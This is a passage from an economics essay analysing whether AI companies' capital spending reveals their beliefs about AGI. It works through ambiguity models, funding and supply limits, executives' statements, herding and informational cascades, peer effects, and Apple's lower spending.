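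In this version of the model, the observer can infer the investor's attitude to ambiguity from the trade-off between consumption today and the safe asset, and can then infer the weights on the candidates from demand for an ambiguous asset. The observer must list the candidates beforehand but can include extra ones, because any that the investor ignores will receive zero weight. With logarithmic utility and only one ambiguous asset, however, the observer cannot separate the weights on two candidates if the asset's average log payoff is the same under both.

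Ambiguity can help separate beliefs from the value of a dollar in each state. Mononen proves in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that choices can identify both under many ambiguity models, including maxmin. This requires "full-dimensional uncertainty", meaning that the decision maker is unsure of the relative likelihood of any two states that matter to them. In his example, a very cautious person buys enough health insurance to be equally well off sick or healthy, so the amount they buy shows how they value money in the two states.

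The same reasoning works for the firm that considers 5% to 30% and loses 100 by staying out. Suppose it can buy any fraction x of the capacity and avoid the same fraction of the loss. Its payoff is −100 + 400x if AGI arrives and −40x if not. The firm buys 22.7%, where the two payoffs are equal. If it bought less, AGI would be the worse outcome, so it would use the 30% figure and want more capacity. Above 22.7%, it would do worse without AGI, so it would use 5% and want less. If a dollar were worth half as much with AGI, the firm would buy 20.8% instead. An observer can therefore infer the relative value of a dollar from the fraction the firm buys, provided the firm cares about AGI only for the money.

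The lowest and highest probabilities of AGI that the firm considers can be inferred from the prices at which it changes how much it buys. If a dollar is worth the same in both states, the firm buys 22.7% of the capacity at any price between 82 and 192. Below 82, it buys all the capacity because even a 5% chance of AGI justifies doing so. Above 192, it buys none because even a 30% chance is too low to justify buying any. A firm with a single belief and linear utility would switch from buying nothing to buying everything at one price, which depends on the odds of AGI multiplied by the relative value of a dollar in the two states.

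Mononen also disputes Baccelli's result that choices can identify a person's beliefs about an event they influence. He argues that different sets of probabilities can explain the same choices, which weakens the case for inferring a lab's beliefs from its efforts to build AGI.

His own result does not remove Klibanoff and colleagues' objection to maxmin, because the recovered range may still combine what the firm knows with how cautious it is. The result also does not apply to events whose probability the firm is sure of. Like Kubler and Polemarchakis's theorem, it would need more than a single year's capex.

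## Limits on funding and supply

So far, the firm in the running example could always buy as much capacity as it wanted. A real firm may want more than it can pay for, or more than anyone can build in time. Its spending then depends on the limit, and an observer who assumes the firm spent as much as it wanted may underestimate its belief in AGI.

### The smallest of three amounts

Write D for the amount of capacity the firm wants, F for the amount it can fund and S for the amount suppliers can deliver. It buys the smallest of the three:

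I = min(D, F, S).

Suppose the firm can buy many units at 100 each, and every unit is worth 60 without AGI. With AGI, the value of the last unit starts at 400 and falls by 10 for each unit the firm buys. A firm that cares only about expected value buys until the last unit breaks even:

p(400 − 10D) + (1 − p)60 = 100, which rearranges to D = 34 − 4/p.

In the table, the firm can fund 20 units and suppliers can deliver 14.

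| Belief in AGI | Units the firm wants | Units it buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | 9 | 9 |
| 20% | 14 | 14 |
| 40% | 24 | 14 |
| 80% | 29 | 14 |

The firm's purchase of 14 units is consistent with any belief from 20% to 100%, but an observer who assumes the firm faces no limits will conclude that its belief is exactly 20%.

Once the limit binds, spending also stops responding to belief. The firm might raise its probability from 40% to 80% after seeing new models, and it would still buy 14 units. Spending can also change while belief stays the same. If suppliers deliver 18 units, a firm with a 40% belief buys 18, and the formula that ignores limits gives a belief of 25%. If they deliver only 9, the formula gives 16%.

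Capex is measured in dollars, so it can also rise because suppliers raise prices in a shortage. If the price goes from 100 to 130 and the firm still buys all 14 units, its spending rises from 1,400 to 1,820 for the same capacity. The last unit is worth 260 with AGI and 60 without it, so buying it at the higher price implies that the firm puts the probability of AGI at no less than (130 − 60)/(260 − 60), or 35%.

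Funding limits are rarely as abrupt as in the example of F, because lenders usually charge more before they refuse. If expensive borrowing adds 14 to the cost of the last unit, a firm that chooses to buy 14 units must put the probability of AGI at 27%, but an observer who ignores the extra cost will again infer 20%.

The lower bound can fail when a firm has already committed to spending. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion in signed leases that have not yet started at seven large technology companies. It also counted more than $2 trillion in guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige the buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. A company that has lost confidence in AGI since signing may still have to spend the money, so its capex partly reflects what it believed a year or more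 ago.

### Amodei's compute arithmetic

In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power, given how soon Amodei expected what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei began his answer with Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year and stood at roughly $10 billion, annualized, at the start of 2026. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

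Data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic would have to order computing capacity for 2027 well before it received the revenue. Supporting $1 trillion of revenue would mean spending $1 trillion a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total. Amodei said that if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He said it could also fail if growth came a year late or was fivefold instead of tenfold.

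The three cases differ more than he suggested. The table is based on the assumptions that all revenue goes to computing and that growth continues at the same rate after 2027.

| Annualized revenue at the end of 2027 | Growth rate | Time until revenue reaches $1 trillion | Total shortfall before then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $800 billion | 8.9-fold | 5 weeks | $10 billion |
| $250 billion | Fivefold | 10 months | $400 billion |
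| $100 billion | Tenfold, a year late | 12 months | $610 billion |

A company that had just reached $800 billion in revenue could probably borrow $10 billion. It would be in danger only if growth stopped there, which would leave it $200 billion short every year. The other two cases support Amodei much better. A single AI lab would have to borrow more than $365 billion in less than a year. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) reports that the debts of all the hyperscalers together have grown by that amount since the end of 2024.

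Amodei gave several reasons for restraint in the same answer, and they have different implications for his beliefs.

He was most uncertain about adoption. He was confident that the technology would arrive within a few years, but thought the trillions in revenue might take another year or two, or perhaps even five. Slow adoption reduces the payoff from AGI within the hardware's life. In the earlier example of servers that last six years, AGI arrives at the end of year two and adds 85 a year, or 340 in total. If customers take two more years to adopt it, the servers earn only 170 extra, and the break-even probability doubles from 11.8% to 23.5%. A lab that expects slow adoption could therefore be quite sure of AGI and still buy little hardware.

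Ruin is a separate matter, because a bankrupt lab loses its existing business as well as the money it spent. Suppose the firm in the running example would lose other business worth 100 if it bought the capacity and AGI did not arrive in time. The break-even probability rises to

(40 + 100) / (340 + 100) = 31.8%,

even if the firm is indifferent to risk. Ruin is also partly a funding limit. A delay of a year would be survivable for a lab whose lenders were willing to wait.

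Amodei said that $10 trillion of computing starting in mid-2027 "can't be produced". This hardware limit has nothing to do with belief, so the absence of a $10 trillion order is not evidence of doubt. It does much less to explain why Anthropic did not buy somewhat more computing than it did.

He also asked whether $1 trillion a year of computing would achieve much more than $300 billion. An AI model's performance improves roughly with the logarithm of the computing used to train it, so each doubling brings about the same improvement but costs twice as much as the last. These diminishing returns reduce how much computing a lab wants, whatever it believes about AGI. In the model, they make D flatter, while a hardware shortage lowers S.

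Patel disagreed, saying that a country of actual geniuses would be worth $5 trillion of computing even if established companies were slow to hire them, because they could start their own companies or work on AI research. He said a lab should want $10 trillion of computing by 2029 even on Amodei's slowest timeline. He thought Anthropic's purchases made sense for someone who expected AI to take about ten years to generate trillions of dollars in value.

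Amodei replied with an estimate that the whole industry was building 10–15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and that this was roughly tripling each year, to 30–40 gigawatts in 2027, 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, the 2029 capacity would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year, about what Patel said a believer should want.

This reply is weaker than it first appears. The figures for 2027 onward extrapolate a trend and combine the plans of companies with different beliefs, many of which may be building for ordinary cloud demand. The trend also looks optimistic so far. Over a five-year commitment, 30–40 gigawatts would cost $1.5–3 trillion. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for the five American hyperscalers in 2027 is below that range, at $1.09 trillion, and TrendForce's forecast of just over $1.5 trillion for nine companies is at the bottom of it. Smaller builders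 would add something to both totals.

When Patel tried the same calculation for Anthropic alone, with 10 gigawatts at about $100 billion a year by 2027 or 2028, Amodei said the numbers were too small but would not give the real ones. He said Anthropic had bought enough compute to profit from strong growth, though not from the full tenfold rate, and that things would have to go "pretty badly" before it was in financial trouble. These purchases are consistent with a short timeline and a strong fear of ruin, but also with Patel's ten-year timeline. Choosing between these explanations requires separate evidence on how fast Amodei expects customers to adopt AI and how large a shortfall Anthropic's investors would cover.

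### Testing for a funding limit with cash flow

Economists have long tested whether funding limits a company's investment by looking at how that investment responds to cash flow. A company that can raise as much as it likes at a fair price should invest according to its opportunities, regardless of how much cash it has. If outside funding is expensive or unavailable, the company should invest more when its own cash flow rises.

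Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen applied the test in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (1988). They studied 422 US manufacturing companies from 1970 to 1984 and estimated

I/K = a + b × Q + c × (CF/K),

where I is investment, K is existing capital, CF is cash flow, and Tobin's Q stands in for investment opportunities. The coefficient c is the extra investment that accompanies an extra dollar of cash flow. They expected it to be highest at companies that paid low dividends, since a company that finds outside money expensive has good reason to keep its profits.

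| Dividends as a share of income, in at least ten of the years | Companies | Extra investment per extra dollar of cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10% | 49 | 46 cents |
| 10–20% | 39 | 36 cents |
| All other companies | 334 | 23 cents |

The results matched the prediction, and many later studies used c as a measure of financing constraints.

Kaplan and Zingales challenged this in *Do Investment–Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (1997). They read the annual reports and financial statements of the same 49 low-dividend companies and found that in about 85% of company-years, the company could have invested more if it had wanted to. Investment was also more sensitive to cash flow at the less constrained companies, the opposite of what we would expect if that sensitivity measured constraint. The 19 companies that never appeared constrained invested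 70 cents of each extra dollar of cash flow, compared with 34 cents at the 22 that had probably been constrained in at least one year.

They argue theoretically that the sensitivity of investment to cash depends on how quickly the cost of borrowing rises. For a company in serious difficulty, that cost may be high but no longer rising. Suppose the return on each additional dollar invested at two firms starts at 30% and falls by 0.1 percentage points per dollar. Using their own cash costs them 10%, so each would invest $200 if it had enough. Both can also borrow, at a rate that climbs steadily from 10% to 15% over the first $50 and then stays at 15%.

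| Cash on hand | Investment | Investment with 10 more in cash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 160 | 165 |
| 60 | 150 | 150 |

The poorer firm falls further short of 200, but an extra 10 in cash does not change its investment, because the firm uses the money to borrow 10 less at 15%.

Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied in 2000 that the 49 companies were too few and too similar to sort this way. They also argued that a company may hold spare cash because it expects trouble borrowing, so holding cash does not show that a company is unconstrained. The debate never produced an agreed cutoff for c, and a high c alone is now weak evidence of a funding limit.

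A more basic problem for AI spending is that Tobin's Q measures investment opportunities poorly, so cash flow may reflect opportunities that Q misses. When a hyperscaler's cloud sales jump, it has more cash and also more reason to expect AI to be profitable. If its capex then rises, the test cannot show whether the extra cash or the higher expectations caused the increase. Separating the two requires a change in funding unconnected to AI, such as a shock to an unrelated part of the company.

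### Free cash flow and borrowing in late 2026

Strong cash flow limited the hyperscalers' need to borrow until 2026, according to 樊's summary of the Federal Reserve's report in *美联储重磅报告* (2026). By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had $62 billion of free cash flow in the twelve months to September, down from $151 billion a quarter earlier. Chittum reports that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter. Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, according to 中财网's *云厂商密集发债 AI投资转向回报验证* (2026).

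These companies borrow to cover their negative free cash flow, so they are not limited to their own cash. Brill, who manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco, counts 2026 bond sales of about $99 billion by Amazon, $80 billion by Alphabet, and $25 billion each by Meta and Oracle, including sales in foreign currencies. His count leaves out Microsoft, which priced $25 billion of notes at the end of October, according to dpa-AFX's *Microsoft Prices $25 Bln Of Senior Unsecured Notes Offering* (2026). Azhar (2026) reported in *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* that it was Microsoft's first US investment-grade bond sale in more than nine years. Amazon also arranged an $80 billion credit line, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026).

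Lenders have so far supplied the money. Debt tied to advanced computing made up about 31% of the investment-grade bonds that nonfinancial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures reported by Lichtenberg. Yet the average investment-grade company still paid less than 0.8 percentage points above government bond yields, according to Brill. The hyperscalers' earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization have also grown by $323 billion since the end of 2024, nearly as much as their debt has. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the buildout's financing is not yet as fragile as the dot-com boom's, but calls the move from cash to debt the main risk.

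Borrowing costs differ a lot between companies. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) compares interest rates on notes that mature in 2046, which are 6.15% for Microsoft, 7.35% for Meta and 8.65% for Oracle. If the full 2.5-point gap between Microsoft and Oracle were added to a data center's discount rate, raising it from 10% to 12.5%, the break-even probability in the running example would rise from 11.8% to 15.3%.

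The companies rank in the same order by the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. At the end of October, a year of protection cost 1.16% of the amount covered for Meta's debt and about 2.75% for Oracle's, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing, looks riskier still. At the end of November, five years of protection on $10 million of its debt cost $2.3 million up front plus $500,000 a year. The same protection for Oracle cost $1 million plus $100,000 a year.

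Funding could tighten further. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach about −$200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive by 2029. He says lenders increasingly prefer completed projects to ones still under construction, and want faster repayment and more collateral. Brill's firm buys these bonds and would gain from better terms for lenders, but his description is consistent with the price gaps.

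### Late capacity and scarce inputs

Microsoft is the clearest recent case of a supply limit. It cut its 2026 capital spending forecast by $5 billion because some contracts for GPUs, the processors that run most AI, slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) attributes the delay to slow data center construction by the outside companies that were to supply the capacity. IREN, a specialist AI cloud company, has moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

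Microsoft expects its capex to speed up in the first half of 2027 as the delayed capacity arrives. An analyst who inferred beliefs from spending alone would mistake the delay for a loss of confidence in October and a recovery a few months later.

Microsoft has also been rationing its chips. In July it was giving them to its own Copilot assistant ahead of customers of its Azure cloud, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Microsoft's Lost Clients Expose A Global AI Compute Shortage* (The Business Index, 2026), a newsletter article, says that Microsoft turned customers away because it lacked capacity, and that it plans to triple its capacity to more than 38 gigawatts by 2032.

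Deliveries run late because particular inputs are in short supply. A data center needs a connection to the electricity grid, which can take years to obtain. Each AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside it) and advanced packaging (the manufacturing step that joins the two). Only a few companies make the memory or do the packaging, and new plants take years to build.

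A surplus of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another, so S is itself the smallest of several amounts. If a firm can get processors for 20 units, memory for 14 and power for nine, it can run nine. Its spending may still exceed the cost of nine units, because it may already have paid for the extra processors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

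Supply problems can also become funding problems. A developer that borrows to build a data center earns nothing until the power arrives but still owes interest. This is one reason lenders now prefer completed projects.

### Which limit binds for each company

No company publishes how much it would buy if funding and supply were unlimited, so the last column below is a judgment based on borrowing costs, cash flow and reports of capacity arriving late.

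| Company | Funding | Supply | Limit more likely to bind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Positive free cash flow; borrows at 6.15% | Late deliveries; rationed capacity | Supply |
| Amazon and Alphabet | Negative free cash flow; large bond sales | Same scarce inputs, but no comparable cut to forecasts | Unclear; probably supply in 2026, with money a growing concern for 2027 |
| Meta | Negative free cash flow; borrows at 7.35% | Same scarce inputs | Unclear; more exposed to the cost of money than Microsoft |
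| Oracle | Borrows at 8.65%; costly default protection | Same scarce inputs | Money |
| CoreWeave | Very costly default protection | Same scarce inputs | Money |
| Anthropic | Risk of ruin if revenue comes late | Could not obtain trillions of dollars of computing at once | Money, except for the very largest orders |

Amazon is the hardest case to judge. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan", and the company's ability to arrange an $80 billion credit line shows that it can still borrow. But Amazon might have planned to invest more if financing had been cheaper. Jassy's statement doesn't rule this out, because it would also be true of a plan that had already been cut to fit the budget.

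Microsoft's capex is the best candidate for a lower bound on how much a company wants to invest, but a company can want more capacity without expecting AGI. The unmet demand its finance chief describes comes from customers who want cloud services now. If those customers alone would pay for the capacity, Microsoft could be investing this much while giving AGI no chance at all. A shortage can also result from a company's earlier caution. If Microsoft lacks capacity in 2026 because it ordered too little in 2024, the shortage is some evidence that in 2024 it expected less demand than it got.

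At Oracle and CoreWeave, spending depends heavily on what lenders believe. A lender that owns no shares in the company gets its money back with interest if AI succeeds and may lose most of it if AI fails, so it cares mainly about the chance of failure. If Oracle cut its capex after another rise in its borrowing costs, the cut would be better evidence about bond investors' fears than about Oracle executives' views of AGI.

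## Spending to match rivals

Rivals' spending may lead a company with plenty of money and hardware to spend more than its own view of AGI would justify. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2003) reviews several causes of such behavior. Other firms' choices can change a firm's payoffs, give it information, or affect how people judge its managers. Each cause affects what an observer can learn about the firm's beliefs from its capex.

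### When staying out costs existing business

Suppose customers want AI services from the company that runs the rest of their computing, and will leave a cloud provider that can't supply those services. The firm in the running example would lose 40 in existing business if it didn't invest. Without AGI, buying the capacity brings in 60 and saves the 40, which covers the cost of 100. The firm therefore breaks even at any probability of AGI, including zero.

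If staying out costs the firm L whether or not AGI arrives, the firm buys when p ≥ (40 − L)/340. If it loses L only when AGI arrives, it buys when p ≥ 40/(340 + L), a threshold that stays above zero however large L is.

| Loss from staying out | Break-even probability if the loss occurs either way | Break-even probability if it occurs only with AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 20 | 5.9% | 11.1% |
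| 40 | 0% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 9.1% |
| 400 | 0% | 5.4% |

A small threat to today's cloud business therefore distorts the inference more than a huge threat that depends on AGI.

The loss also depends on how many rivals build. In an example with five identical firms, each rival that builds takes 10 from a firm that doesn't. The break-even probability is 11.8% if no rival builds, 5.9% if two do and zero if all four do. If every firm puts the chance of AGI at 5%, it is stable for all five to build or for none to, depending on what they expect the others to do. A firm that expects all its rivals to build will build too, because building loses 23 on average while staying out loses 40. Total spending can therefore be zero or 500 with the same beliefs, and each firm is 23 worse off on average when all of them build than when none does.

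Rivals' capacity can also discourage investment by creating a glut. Suppose that once four rivals have built, the firm's own capacity would be worth only 200 with AGI and 40 without it. A firm that would lose 40 by staying out then breaks even at a 12.5% probability of AGI, slightly above its original break-even point.

Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, models a race of this kind. The model is mainly about people's spending on education, but Kuhle also applies it to companies that train chatbots. A share α of the return to skill comes from a competitor's own skill, and the rest comes from being better than average. Each competitor pays to get ahead, but they cannot all be ahead, so together they overspend. If skill rises with the logarithm of spending, Kuhle's conditions imply that they spend

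(1/α)^(1/(1 − αc))

times what would be best for them jointly, where c measures how steeply earnings rise with skill. With α and c both at 0.5, that is 2.5 times. Capex could therefore more than double because of rivalry, with no change in what anyone expects from AI.

Kuhle also argues that returns to skill may rise so fast that companies invest everything they can borrow, and points to Alphabet, which had cash flow of $165 billion in 2025 and planned $185 billion of AI capex for 2026. But if skill rises only with the logarithm of spending, as Amodei described for AI models, and c is below 1, companies stop before they reach their borrowing limit.

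### Learning from earlier investors

A firm might also invest because it takes a rival's purchase as evidence. Abhijit Banerjee showed in 1992 how this can lead people to disregard their own information, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (1992). In an informational cascade, someone who has seen earlier choices does best to copy them, whatever their own information suggests.

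*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains cascades with a model in which people decide one after another and see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. To adapt the model to the running example, suppose five firms start with a belief of exactly 11.8%, which leaves them undecided. Each does its own research on AGI and gets a favorable or unfavorable signal that is right 70% of the time.

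The first firm buys after a favorable signal raises its belief to 23.7%. The second firm can infer that signal from the purchase. If its own signal is favorable, it buys too. If not, the two signals cancel, its belief returns to 11.8%, and it tosses a coin. Suppose it buys.

The third firm knows that the first signal was favorable and that the second probably was. Before looking at its own research, it puts the chance of AGI at 28.9%. An unfavorable signal would lower this only to 14.8%, which is still above the break-even probability, so the firm buys regardless of what its research shows. The fourth and fifth firms therefore learn nothing from its purchase, so they face the same choice and also buy.

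An observer who sees five purchases could draw very different conclusions, depending on how much evidence the observer thinks they contain:

| What the observer takes the five purchases to contain | Implied probability of AGI |
| --- | --- |
| One favorable signal | 23.7% |
| One favorable signal and one that was probably favorable (the cascade) | 28.9% |
| Two favorable signals | 42.1% |
| Five favorable signals | 90.2% |

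The spending of all five firms provides at most as much information as two firms' research would, and slightly less in this version. Four of the five firms' signals might even have been unfavorable, in which case the chance of AGI based on their pooled research would be 1%. If AGI is not coming, all five firms still buy 19.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% if each had relied only on its own research.

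Hyperscalers differ from these firms in ways that make a pure cascade less likely. They choose how much to spend as well as whether to spend, and the amount could reveal how strong a rival's evidence is, although a shortage of chips or power would hide some of that. Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and colleagues stress. In the example, one unfavorable public signal, as reliable as a private one, would lower the belief of a firm whose own research was unfavorable from 14.8% to 7%, so it would not buy. The hyperscalers have revised their budgets many times since 2023, as much new public evidence about AI has appeared. It's hard to believe that their 2026 spending still rests on what the first two investors knew.

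### Copying to protect a reputation

Managers may copy their peers even when they learn nothing from them. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that a manager who worries about their reputation in the job market may ignore useful private information and copy other managers. In the paper's model, some managers are capable and others are not, and nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which. Capable managers tend to receive the same signals, while the others receive noise. Making the same choice as a peer therefore suggests that both are capable. If the investment fails, they can share the blame.

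Scharfstein and Stein thought this required capable managers to make related errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that it usually doesn't. Suppose half of managers are capable and get the right signal 90% of the time, while the rest get it half the time. A manager is then 64% likely to be capable if their signal turns out to be right, and 17% likely if it turns out to be wrong.

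Suppose a project has a 60% chance of success before anyone studies it. One manager gets a good signal and invests. A second manager then gets a bad signal, which cancels the first and returns the chance to 60%. If investors take her decision at face value, she can expect them to put her chance of being capable at 45% on average if she invests and 36% if she declines. She therefore has a reason to invest even if the project would earn 50 when it succeeds and lose 100 when it fails, an average loss of 10. Investors who understand her motives learn nothing from her decision.

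In this version of the model, a manager who wants to look right backs the more likely outcome, which may not be the better bet. At a 30% chance of AGI, the capacity in the running example is worth 162 and costs 100, but it will probably disappoint, so a manager who cared only about looking right would not buy it. Reputation can push companies into long-shot spending on AGI only if shared blame matters more to managers than being wrong.

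Reputation probably affects some companies more than others. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* models decision makers who are less likely to herd when their reputations are high, because they trust their own signals more and can better survive a bad outcome. They are more likely to herd when their information is highly correlated, as it probably is among hyperscalers, which follow the same AI research and buy similar chips. The paper tests the theory on stock analysts, whose mistakes cost much less than a data center. Zuckerberg has less reason than most chief executives to seek safety in copying rivals, since Meta's other shareholders cannot remove him.

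### What executives say about underinvesting

In July 2024 an analyst asked Alphabet whether the industry might be about to overbuild. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (*2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024). Alphabet's capital spending was $13.2 billion in the second quarter of 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024), about one-fourth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026.

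Pichai gave two reasons, neither of which requires AGI to arrive soon. The first was that surplus infrastructure would remain useful across Alphabet's businesses for years. In the running example, this means a high payoff without AGI, and it would be a reason to build even if Alphabet had no rivals. The second was that failing to be at the front would have serious downsides, which fits the example's cost of staying out.

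Zuckerberg's version depends more on AGI. In September 2025 he said that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He said Meta would be "out of position" if it planned for superintelligence in five years and it was possible in three (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). This is also a harm from staying out, but Meta would suffer it only if the technology arrived early, so the remark implies some belief that it might.

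The implied belief could still be modest. Suppose building for the early date would waste $200 billion if the date was wrong, and being late would cost Meta its entire May 2026 value of about $1.5 trillion. Building early would be worthwhile if the probability of the early date was above 200/1,700, again 11.8%. If being late would cost $500 billion instead, the threshold would be 29%.

Zuckerberg also said that Meta's survival did not depend on AI's success, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money. Amodei's remarks fit that difference. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* (2026) quotes him as saying in December 2025 that competition between companies, and with authoritarian countries, created "a lot of pressure to push things", the clearest admission by any of these executives that rivalry affects investment. His bankruptcy warning to Patel two months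 later suggests that a lab can face the same pressure as Meta and still be unable to act on it.

In his April 2026 letter to Amazon shareholders, Jassy called AI a "land rush" and promised, "We're not going to be conservative in how we play this." People rush to claim land only when others might take it, so this also fits rival-matching. But Jassy also wrote that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the capacity, including more than $100 billion from OpenAI, and that AWS still had demand it could not serve. Two large customers had asked to buy all of its 2026 capacity on Graviton, a general-purpose processor. Orders like these would justify much of the spending even if Amazon had no rivals to match.

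In October, Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, said of long-term investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late." *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win* (Lake, 2026) reports that she also rejected a warning by Jefferies' Christopher Wood that the boom would destroy capital. She thought it illogical that a company short of capacity could not earn a return on more. Her first point is mainly about how long data centers take to build, which would matter to a monopolist too. Her second is weaker, because a shortage today does not guarantee good prices after every competitor has finished building.

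None of these executives described deferring to a rival's judgment or protecting a reputation. Their silence is weak evidence that they did neither, since an executive who was doing either would have good reason not to tell shareholders.

### Why similar spending does not show imitation

The hyperscalers' capex has risen together since 2023, but this pattern can't show whether they are copying one another. The economist Charles Manski explained why in 1993. He called the difficulty the reflection problem, because a person and their mirror image move together, and an observer who doesn't know how mirrors work can't tell which one causes the other to move.

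Manski separated three reasons why members of a group behave alike. They may respond to one another's behavior, respond to one another's characteristics, or share circumstances that affect them all. Only the first is imitation in the ordinary sense. To see the difficulty, let d be good news about AI that every company receives, and s be the resulting rise in each company's spending. Suppose companies ignore their rivals and spend 2 for each unit of news:

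s = 2d.

Alternatively, they spend 1 for each unit of news and add half of their rivals' average increase, s̄:

s = d + 0.5s̄.

If all companies are alike, then s = s̄, and the second equation also gives s = 2d, so the data would be identical in both cases. In the second case, the companies' own reading of the news accounts for only half of the rise, so an observer who ignored imitation would think the news had persuaded them twice as much as it did.

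Hyperscalers' spending would rise and fall together even if their executives ignored competitors, because the companies face many of the same conditions. They see the same model releases, buy from the same chipmakers and borrow in the same bond market. They also share customers, since the large AI labs rent from several of them at once.

An economist can get around this problem by finding something that changes peers' investment without directly affecting the firm's own prospects. In *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?*, Maria Cecilia Bustamante and Laurent Frésard used the way companies learn from unrelated businesses nearby. They found that a firm invests considerably more when its product-market peers do. The effect was stronger in concentrated markets and for smaller firms with less precise information, which fits learning from peers. Thierry Foucault and Frésard had earlier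 found that a one-standard-deviation rise in peers' stock market valuations was associated with about 6% more investment, and they also saw signs that managers were learning from those valuations.

These results make it plausible that hyperscalers respond to one another, but do not show how much. Their market is concentrated, which suggests a larger effect, but they are also huge and well informed, which suggests a smaller one. The effect would be hard to estimate directly with so few companies. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* that, in a dataset covering more than 500 firms over ten years, very large technology capex is confined to fewer than half a dozen firms over two years.

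### Apple as a contrast

Apple is the obvious example of a company that didn't follow the hyperscalers. It spent about $12.7 billion on property and equipment in its 2025 fiscal year, less than a fifth of what Meta spent in calendar 2025. Apple could have afforded more, and it had seen the same AI news as the hyperscalers and watched them spend.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to score companies' use of AI from 1 to 5 based on their annual reports. Every member of the "Magnificent Seven" large technology companies except Apple has scored 5 since 2023. Yu and colleagues write that Apple is widely viewed as lagging its peers. The score measures how deeply a company uses AI, so it doesn't explain the capex gap by itself. Nvidia and Tesla also score 5, though they aren't hyperscalers.

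Apple may spend less than its rivals because it thinks AGI is less likely, but it also has less to gain from owning data centers. It sells devices and services, and has no large cloud business whose customers would leave if it ran short of AI capacity. It can also buy AI from others, and in January 2026 it announced a deal to base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. If the capacity that costs 100 were worth 200 to Apple with AGI and 40 without it, Apple's break-even probability would be 37.5%. Apple would then decline to buy if it put the probability of AGI at 30%, while a hyperscaler with the payoffs in the running example would buy at 15%, so the company that thought AGI more likely would spend less.

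Different payoffs also explain how Apple could learn from its rivals without copying them. In the cascade example, the five purchases justified a belief of 28.9%, which would still be too low for Apple to buy. Apple is better evidence against the idea that reputation forces every large technology company to spend, because its managers have put up with years of criticism for being behind on AI. The iPhone's success may have made that easier for them than it would be for the head of a cloud business.

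### When companies misjudge their rivals

A company that spends to match its rivals is responding to what it thinks they will do, and it could be wrong. Economists who estimate games between firms usually assume equilibrium, meaning each firm correctly anticipates how the others tend to behave. Applied to AI capex, that assumption could distort estimates of a company's belief in AGI.

In the earlier example of five firms, each firm that builds takes 10 from any rival that stays out. Suppose one firm expects all four rivals to build, but only one does. The firm expected to lose 40 by staying out, so it would have built at any probability of AGI. An analyst who assumes that it predicted its rivals correctly will think it expected to lose only 10, and will conclude that its probability of AGI is at least 8.8%. If the firm instead expected one rival to build and all four did, the analyst will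 think its decision to build is consistent with any probability of AGI, although the firm's probability must be at least 8.8%.

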